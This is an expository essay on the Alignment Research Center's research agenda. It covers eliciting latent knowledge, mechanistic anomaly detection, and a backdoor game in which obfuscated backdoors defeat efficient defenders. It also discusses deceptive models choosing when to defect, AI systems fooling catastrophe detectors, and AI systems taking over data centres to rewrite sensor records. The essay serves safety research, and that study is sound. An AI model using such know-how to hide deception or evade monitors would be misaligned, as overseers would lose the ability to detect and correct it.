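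If no discriminator exists, even correct labels for every scene, including those with perfect tampering, would not train a reporter to give the right answers on new scenes. A penalty that favoured honest reporters would not help either, since training cannot find a reporter that does not exist. "Eliciting" then seems the wrong word, because in a deep sense the model does not know that it is tampering with the sensors.

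The causal-role definition does not settle whether a model knows that 561 is composite when it runs the Fermat test on 561 and the number passes. On the removal reading, the model does not use this fact. The test produces the intermediate value 67, where some primes would give −1, but both values square to 1, so swapping one for the other would not change the result. Like the vault predictor's record of the rain, the information can be read from the model but does not affect its output.

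On the explanatory reading, the model does use the fact, because the explanation of why 561 passes for every *a* relies on its factors 3, 11 and 17. That explanation would be the same even if nobody had found an efficient way to recognise Carmichael numbers, or if none existed. This reading would therefore count some facts as knowledge even though no reporter could report them.

Christiano allows that one might say such a model does not know about the tampering, so its failure is not a failure of ELK, but he warns against relying on this argument. If knowledge were clearly defined, he could imagine distinguishing this case from an alignment failure, as he would for an AI that started a nuclear war in the way a similarly competent human might. While "knowledge" remains vague, people can use the word to dismiss every failure they do not understand. Whatever the failure is called, the AI would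 still be carrying out creative, competent plans that disempower humanity.

### Cost returns to the definition

One could add a condition to the causal-role definition to ensure that people can elicit what a model knows. The model would know a fact if the fact helps explain its predictions and an efficient procedure can detect when the fact does so. Requiring efficiency limits computation, so the new definition again measures knowledge partly by how hard it is to elicit, which the causal-role definition was supposed to avoid.

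The amount of computation matters less here than under the original definition, where a human simulator that needed little computation could make a model count as ignorant of something it used. Here the explanation determines which fact is at issue, and a simulator does not qualify, however little computation it needs, because it does not distinguish the mechanisms. But the definition still has to set a limit on computation somewhere. Trying small divisors quickly shows that 561 is composite, but would never finish on a product of three 100-digit primes. If this were the only method, the model would count as knowing that the small number was composite but not that the large one was, although the same mechanism makes both pass.

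The condition also does not specify whether the procedure only has to exist or people must be able to find it. If existence is enough, a machine that ran the Fermat test in 1900 knew which numbers were composite, because the Miller–Rabin test would have worked then too. If people must be able to find the procedure, the machine acquired this knowledge in the 1970s without any change to its parts. The second version is more useful for safety, since people cannot use a discriminator they do not have, but it is hard to accept as an account of what is in the model.

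### Christiano's odds

The Alignment Research Center's main plan in 2022 was to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished. Christiano gave this claim about a 20% chance of being true.

One argument for the claim is that it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without leaving a detectable trace. Christiano also knew of no clear counterexample. Primality came closest, but good tests for it exist. Determinants are another case where a computation depends on a structure that it never makes explicit. The determinant of a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) is zero because there is no way to pair each row with a different column using only nonzero entries. For rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) there are two such pairings, but they cancel, since 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. Replacing the nonzero entries with new random numbers separates the two cases,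 because the first determinant stays at zero and the second almost certainly does not.

One reason to doubt the claim is that it would apply to every circuit, and so would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. Few statements that general are true. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for the claim, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so anyone faced with an awkward example could decide that its mechanisms were not really distinct. Even if a discriminator always exists, people may be unable to find it.

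In practice, people still lack a reliable test for telling mechanisms apart. Keenan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that researchers can often check a network's output against correct labels but cannot reliably determine whether a normal or an anomalous mechanism produced it. This is a limit of current methods, and it leaves open whether an efficient test is possible. The most relevant later theory concerns backdoors, where the problem can be stated exactly.

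### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a given class.
2. Chance picks an input *x*∗ from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*∗ from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
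4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*∗ with the trigger, each with probability 50%, and has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The defender sees the function's complete description and can also run the function on random inputs.

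The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess. The defender also judges one input at a time, as in MAD, which is easier than judging a whole model. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, other researchers had already used digital signatures to build backdoored models that no efficient procedure can tell from ordinary ones by inspection alone.

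If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks this is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

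The defender can win by learning a new function from samples of the suspect one, using it to predict the output on the given input, repeating this many times and taking a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output, the defender reports a backdoor. Suppose *f*∗ differs from *f* on one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. With 200,000 samples per prediction, each set of samples has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input. When the samples are clean, the learning method errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

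This strategy takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also showed that the reverse does not hold in a setting where programs can consult a shared random function, by constructing a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

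Decision trees allow a faster defence that involves no learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender counts the bits the tree reads on the given input and reports a backdoor if there are too many.

To see why this works, suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and *f*∗ may differ from *f* on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches leaves at depths *d* and *d*∗ in the two trees, the trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to the *d* + *d*∗ questions along those paths. At least one input in 2 to the power *d* + *d*∗ does so, which means that *d* + *d*∗ must be at least 60 and one of the depths must be at least 30. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, less than one in a million. The deep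 leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computed its answer. It is the defence in their paper closest to MAD, but it is difficult to extend. One possible extension would look for backdoors in logical formulas by checking for a gate with an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Given *n* input bits, let *f* be 1 when the last two are both 1. Let *f*∗ be 1 on the same inputs, and also when the last bit is the only 0. The two functions differ only on that one additional input.

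The obvious formula for *f*∗ has a part that is 1 only when the first *n* − 1 bits are all 1. When *n* = 30, this happens on one input in about 537 million, so the trigger stands out. Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. No gate then does anything unusual on the trigger, so a detector that measures how strange each activation is would miss this backdoor, even with perfect knowledge of the normal range. Rewriting the formula would reveal the backdoor, which suggests a mechanistic defence may need to simplify the computation before looking for anomalies.

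### Hiding an exception

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence is possible for general circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is an efficient way to scramble a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was scrambled. In 2021, cryptographers showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

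The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce bits that look random to anyone without the key. The original *f* is an obfuscated circuit for this function. To make *f*∗, the attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger. The punctured key still gives the right output on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the output on the trigger. The attacker then stores the wrong answer for the trigger as a special case and obfuscates the whole circuit.

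The proof uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key and stores the right answer. It behaves exactly like *f*, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from *f*∗ only in the stored bit, and someone with only the punctured key cannot tell the right bit from a random one. So an efficient defender can correctly tell *f* from *f*∗ only negligibly more than half the time, even when holding the trigger.

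A defender with unlimited time would win easily, because *f*∗ differs from *f* on a single input out of 2ⁿ. The circuit contains the information and uses it, even on the strict removal reading, because changing the stored bit changes the output on the trigger. The causal-role definition is therefore clearly met, whereas in the Fermat example it was doubtful whether the model used the fact at all. Only the amount of computation required keeps the defender from detecting the special case.

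The theorem rules out an efficient general method for getting the discriminator from the finished circuit, but it is consistent with the claim that a discriminator always exists. Any particular *f*∗ has a very short one, which checks whether the input is *x*∗. An obfuscated circuit that outputs 1 when either of two conditions A and B is true also has one, since whoever wrote the circuit can evaluate A and B separately. The theorem also leaves open a more modest goal, that finding the discriminator should be no harder than finding the circuit was, because the attacker who built *f*∗ already knew the trigger.

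### What this means for trained weights

In this theory, backdoors serve partly as an analogy for a deceptive model. The original function corresponds to a reliably cooperative model, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε would be small here, because a model that misbehaved on more than about 1/VC of its inputs would do so often enough for training to correct it.

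The voting strategy relies on the trigger having been chosen at random, so that fresh samples will usually miss it, but a deceptive model chooses when to defect through its own reasoning. Learning a new model from samples might also reproduce the deception, since a similar learning process produced it before. A mechanistic defence would be more promising if it could detect the step in which the model concludes that training is over. Christiano and colleagues had few examples of such defences, and did not know whether efficient ones exist even for circuits with few layers relative to their size.

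Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured key inside a perfect obfuscator. But it may well produce weights that are obfuscated in a looser sense, and people already find most trained networks very hard to understand. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center concludes that standard analysis of finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to watch models during training. In the 2024 construction, a defender who had the original key could compute the correct output and compare it with the actual output.

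### If the general claim fails

Christiano thinks indistinguishable mechanisms would be a problem for nearly every approach to alignment. Interpretability would not help, because even a researcher who understood the model in some sense could not efficiently tell why it favoured a plan. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, would fail if the best plans came from opaque predictors that nobody could question, although the result might be a safe but uncompetitive system. Christiano still expects these problems could remain manageable for a long time, possibly even with systems well beyond human ability.

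He outlines three fallback options, each of which uses some feature of sensor tampering other than its unusual mechanism. The most direct is to make tampering harder than the task. People could install many redundant sensors and use AI systems to look for weaknesses in them. They would only need to decide, by a very cautious standard, whether a given record of actions and observations might involve tampering, rather than build a sensor that always detects a robot rebellion. They could also watch for attempts to build or hire another agent to do the tampering.

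Christiano has two worries about this. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, an AI that took over the data centre could always rewrite it. Also, in such a world the most capable AI systems would favour tampering and only the balance of physical power would hold them back, so a single mistaken assumption could be disastrous.

Another option is to make sensors just strong enough that nobody can tamper with them by accident. A planner that tried random actions would then almost never succeed in tampering, so the danger would come from a system that proposes tampering unusually often. Such a system might have to aim at tampering, and its own computation might then distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor's does not. Christiano regards this last step as the main obstacle, since a system might learn to propose successful plans without making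 the distinction. But he could not easily turn the primality example into a counterexample, which suggests that proposing and predicting may differ in an important way.

The remaining option is to assume that the AI understands its situation, and then check that it does. This requires a formal definition of knowledge, a method that detects any tampering the AI knows about, and evidence that the AI knows enough for the method to work. A predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of people and cameras may be unable to mistake a faked picture for a real face the way the Fermat test mistakes 561 for a prime. A person in a room has far more internal structure to get wrong than primality does. Christiano also suggests defining knowledge by the ability to answer certain questions honestly, and tracking how hard it is for the AI to answer them. A rise in difficulty would give people some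 warning that the assumption was failing.

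## Whether explanations of large models can be found

A test for telling mechanisms apart needs an explanation of the usual mechanism to compare new cases with. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its plan into three steps: define explanations, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a new case fits them. ARC had some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible, but no simple account of why the second should be.

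Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, usually want explanations that are short or that a person can follow. ARC's goal is more modest in this respect, because it needs only explanations that a program can use to distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture. ARC thought most kinds of successful interpretability would provide them. For example, if researchers found a neuron that represents the diamond, and checked when it fires and how it affects the predicted picture, they would have done the hard part of explaining the picture. Whatever makes ARC's explanations hard to find therefore probably makes interpretability hard in general.

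### Searching for an explanation during training

Once we have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores explanations, finding one is a well-defined search problem. The simplest reason for optimism would be that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together needed no more than that, an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than one for the model.

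Nobody trains models by exhaustive search, so the argument has to work step by step. Suppose training makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that reduce the loss. Someone who has a good explanation of the model at step *N* needs to update the explanation for step *N* + 1, and that update should be no larger than the change to the model. ARC thought that if this worked for random search, it would very plausibly work for gradient descent too.

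But explanations can be larger than models. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while the explanation of some correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Each cell is alive or dead, so describing an arbitrary pattern of this size takes 250 bits, and the relevant pattern could be much larger. A search only powerful enough to find the rules could not be expected to find the pattern.

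ARC replied that a pattern has to occur often to cause a large correlation. In the earlier example, a glider has about a 0.004% chance of starting at any given place, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells starts with about 40 of them. A search that examines as many random cells as the model simulates will come across gliders as quickly as the model produces them. The search still has to identify these five cells as important, but it doesn't have to come up with the pattern without having seen it. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

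The evidence for this conjecture was that ARC had found no clear counterexample. ARC also thought an argument that mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished would more likely than not extend to finding explanations. This is limited support, since Christiano gave only a 20% chance that mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished.

A possible objection is that ARC has moved the whole difficulty of alignment into finding explanations. ARC answered that people have struggled even to define what they want from an aligned AI, so reducing the problem to a well-defined search would be progress even if the search proved intractable. It would also give interpretability researchers a precise target and a way to measure how close they were to it.

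### Facts that are not in the weights

Matolcsi raised a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, an event with a long history of causes that GPT-2 does not contain. An explanation of the model therefore has to include the link between the two words as a brute fact about the training data. Any explanation needs some facts of this kind, but one that also includes "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as a brute fact will miss any deception behind the good behaviour.

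In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line between the two. The idea was that a search with a limited budget would explain the most important things first, as judged by a suitable loss function. Matolcsi's counterexample is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better, but a search for it might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception.

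One could tell the search to explain only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi doubted that this instruction makes sense for every network, giving the example of a tiny one that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The instruction would also make the explanatory version of the causal-role definition circular. That definition uses the explanation to determine what the model knows, but finding the explanation would require determining this first.

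One reply in the comments compared the search with ordinary training. Gradient descent determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others, without anyone specifying a rule. A loss function for explanations might do the same, and treat a fact as brute only to the extent that training did. Deliberate deception would involve reasoning inside the model, so it would not count as brute. Matolcsi was not convinced, because training compresses facts when this improves predictions, but explaining a model's hidden scheme would not improve the model's performance. The search would therefore need some other incentive to explain the scheme.

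An ARC researcher initially hoped to postpone the question by studying networks trained on formally defined tasks. After further discussion, they agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

### Tools and other agents

A model's success can also depend on things outside it. If it runs code in a Python interpreter, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the interpreter works. If it searches the internet, the explanation has to include some information about what is there. ARC concluded that an explanation could at best contain as much information about these things as the model has. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success rather than the success it predicts.

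Events that depend on other agents are harder still to explain. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, though few customers know where the shop buys its food or how it gets there. Matolcsi thinks any concise explanation of events in a world full of agents will include steps like this. Such steps are teleological explanations, which ARC had rejected for the predictor. If the vault's AI hires a guard to keep the diamond on camera, the explanation "the guard is competent and does what the AI pays for" fits whether the guard protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

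Christiano answered these objections in 2026, after returning to ARC. He largely agreed with the objection about other agents. An AI that builds another AI will be unsure whether the new one is aligned, as people would be, and ARC does not promise that every later system will be safe. ARC would offer the AI the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers. This is a reasonable limit for a research programme, but it does not explain the case of the hired guard.

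For tools, Christiano proposes to learn facts about the environment separately, with the same kinds of flexible model already used in machine learning. One such fact might be that a calculator gives the right result for any expression the AI types in. Because the AI learned about its environment by reducing its loss, he thinks that learning everything about the environment needed to predict that loss would capture at least everything the AI could have learned.

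Christiano would deal with "the model behaves well" by preferring simple facts. For example, the link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters, but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model. He would prefer a collection of simpler facts that together imply the good behaviour. Such a collection doesn't have to exist for every system, since the outputs of a randomly chosen function have no shorter description than a list. He argues that a model capable of misalignment must have internal machinery for planning, memory and inference, and that this leaves plenty to explain. He has spent time thinking about this step, but ARC has not tested it.

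ARC has also changed its plan for the search budget. It now imagines a family of estimators, G*ₘ*(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and *m* is the amount of computation allowed. For a model with a trillion parameters, π would have roughly a trillion parameters and would describe the structure the model acquired in training. π would not be written for any particular question, although a very specific question that takes *n* bits to state might need another *n* bits of advice. π would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would handle them by computing for longer.

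This removes the need to rank facts by importance, but it makes the plan more ambitious because ARC now has to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, ARC expects to be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

### Sampling the world but not the model

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 research overview turns this distinction into the rule that people may learn about the data from samples but must analyse the model mechanistically. People have to count how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, because they can't deduce it. The model needs different treatment because training has optimised its parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way. This reasoning is weaker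 when the data come from other agents, such as a robber who wants to fool people.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that a mechanistic method cannot rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a model as well as to the whole. For example, a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples does not justify the conclusion that they are correlated in general.

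A simple case shows how the two kinds of learning could work together. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. The model outputs 1 if the input is above 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. With 1,000 samples, counting how often the model outputs 1 gives a typical error of 0.12 percentage points, nearly as large as the frequency itself. If we instead use the same samples to estimate the mean and calculate the frequency from the resulting normal distribution, the typical error is about 0.014 percentage points.

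The gain depends on the inputs following a normal distribution. If extreme inputs are more common than under that distribution, the calculation will be wrong, and 1,000 samples may not reveal the mistake. ARC says it has spent very little time on realistic distributions, though it now regards handling them as a series of bounded technical questions.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates this with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of them, but if 3 turned out to make up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if they could not turn it into a proof.

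Modest coincidences can happen by chance, without an underlying reason. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Hilton, who leads research at ARC with Christiano, explained that the principle covers only coincidences that occur much more often than expected from this sort of count.

Matolcsi considered the principle dubious, though plausible. He and his colleagues found a simple argument for nearly every famous theorem and conjecture they examined. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed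 to the view that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

A trained neural network is a coincidence in the relevant sense, because its loss is far lower than a random network's. If the principle holds for networks, the structure of the weights explains the low loss.

### A version for circuits

To make the principle precise enough that it could be proved false, ARC restated it for reversible circuits, which take 3*n* bits, return 3*n* bits, and give a different output for every input. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

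When *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffling of all possible strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such cases, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have none. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ten ones, which is an obvious reason for P to hold.

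ARC conjectures that there is an efficient program, the verifier, that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with property P, some advice of length at most polynomial in the circuit's size would make the verifier accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice would make it accept.

Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. Every circuit with property P would then have a short proof of it. The 99% version lets the verifier accept some circuits without the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* without any apparent pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in *n* zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of still ending in *n* zeros afterwards. P therefore holds with a probability of about 37%, which is too high for it to be an outrageous coincidence.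 A verifier that accepts every such circuit will often be wrong, but the 99% version allows this because such circuits are rare.

One of ARC's earlier, simpler versions of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle these without any explanation by running them on a few random inputs. The final version avoids this loophole as far as ARC knows, but it might have others. It also doesn't require the advice to describe the circuit's structure, and it could be true even if nobody could find the advice. If the conjecture is false for a substantial reason, ARC says it may change direction after losing faith that neural networks are explainable.

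### The matching sampling principle

A conjecture about circuits is a poor guide for day-to-day research, so in 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a measurable target, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, a mechanistic method given a suitable explanation can estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling can.

Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle requires an estimator that, given the weights θ and an explanation π, has an error no larger than this and takes at most a constant factor more time than sampling. The length of π may be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. This requirement is too easy to meet, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input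 into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and asks for the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. If *c* has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many for π to list.

Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the explanation can describe this reuse. But perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1 by chance. The explanation then specifies which bits matter, and the estimator checks all 1,024 settings.

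The estimator must not generalise from the cases it has tried. Suppose its only explanation is an argument that a circuit's average output is 0, and it then finds that a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs all give 1. It should return 100/2ⁿ as the average, whereas a sampler would return 1.

Matching sampling in every case is meant to be a step towards beating it when there is structure to exploit. For example, a program might report a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for all three conditions to coincide takes about 10¹⁸. But if a model could bring about all three at once, an estimate that assumed independence would be far too low, so the explanation has to account for how the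 conditions arise.

The principle is only that the explanation exists. A second version, "train and explain", adds a program that monitors training and builds π in parallel, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining takes as long as training, producing a model requires twice as much computation. ARC would consider that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Results for random networks

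ARC first met its target on some fairly artificial problems, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities at once. Its main result since then, by Wu and colleagues, is that an improved form of cumulant propagation beats sampling on random multilayer perceptrons that are wide enough for their depth.

In experiments on networks of width 256, the method's advantage over sampling depended strongly on depth. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, their error was lower than sampling's by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

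Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is their width, and *K* is the highest order of cumulant tracked. When *K* is 4, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by 16, and doubling the width would divide it by 16. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error becomes very small.

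The method does best on rare events. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, it beat every alternative tested until the events were rarer than roughly one in 50 million. Sampling with the same budget becomes worse than guessing a probability of zero once an event is rarer than one in 5,700.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, people can also use them for training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on any inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the method is reliable only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

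### What is missing for trained networks

For a trained network, an estimator would need advice about the structure that training has added. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that this advice could describe a more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the actual weights look like a random draw from it. Methods for random networks might then apply. Such a description would amount to a compressed version of the model. ARC doubts that the idea works quite as stated. For instance, a model might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights, and a short description of the weights might then give little information about the result.

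AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why compression alone is not enough. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training determine all of its weights. Together they form a very short description of the weights, but anyone using it would have to repeat the training. ARC's best guess is that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

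In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on one kind of trained network, which has a single, very wide hidden layer and changes only its output weights during training. Cumulant propagation can fail even for this network, so the researchers approximate the network by a polynomial and put the polynomial's coefficients into π. They believe a program could learn these coefficients alongside training. The method then requires summing an infinite series, which at the time of the report they could do only if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input.

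Obfuscation could hide structure in a model's finished weights, so ARC plans to record the structure as training adds it. Matolcsi found this daunting for language models, which spend most of their training learning to predict text. The explanation would have to account for that general ability, then adapt when later training gave the model a specific task. A company may also build its new system on a model it trained years ago without this record, and ARC might have to ask it to retrain from scratch.

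ARC's 2026 overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice. It considers good examples in simple models of computation a major success, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### ARC's odds and Anthropic's change of focus

The overview's plan is to watch training, turn the structure into advice, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is an optional addition. Work on it is mostly deferred, and it still lacks a precise conjecture. The overview's author could not explain how MAD would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either.

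Setting MAD aside leaves the problem it was meant to solve unsolved. Someone still has to define a catastrophe, and ARC's simplest proposal is a detector made from other AI systems. A model smarter than the detector may learn to fool it, as a thief fools the vault's cameras. Even an accurate estimate of how often the detector fires would then not measure how often catastrophes happen.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, as the 2022 argument claimed. He gives this a less than 50-50 chance, but the history of mathematics gives him some hope, because people have generally managed to explain by hand the surprising patterns they found by hand.

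He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models that learned from real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while he gave them about 0%, partly because few of the necessary algorithms had even been outlined.

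Other groups have moved towards less complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor what happens inside them. The team also has to investigate real misbehaviour, such as attacks by AI systems on real computers. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains.

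These decisions are only indirect evidence about ARC's bet. They partly reflect urgent needs, and Anthropic sought explanations that people could read. But ARC expected its own approach to face the same main obstacles, and Christiano describes ambitious interpretability as quite similar to ARC's agenda.

Some recent evidence is more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers this an important finding but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved. For ARC's purposes, knowing each neuron's main job would be a starting point, but an explanation would also have to show how the neurons together produce a particular prediction, accurately enough to tell when the prediction has a different cause.
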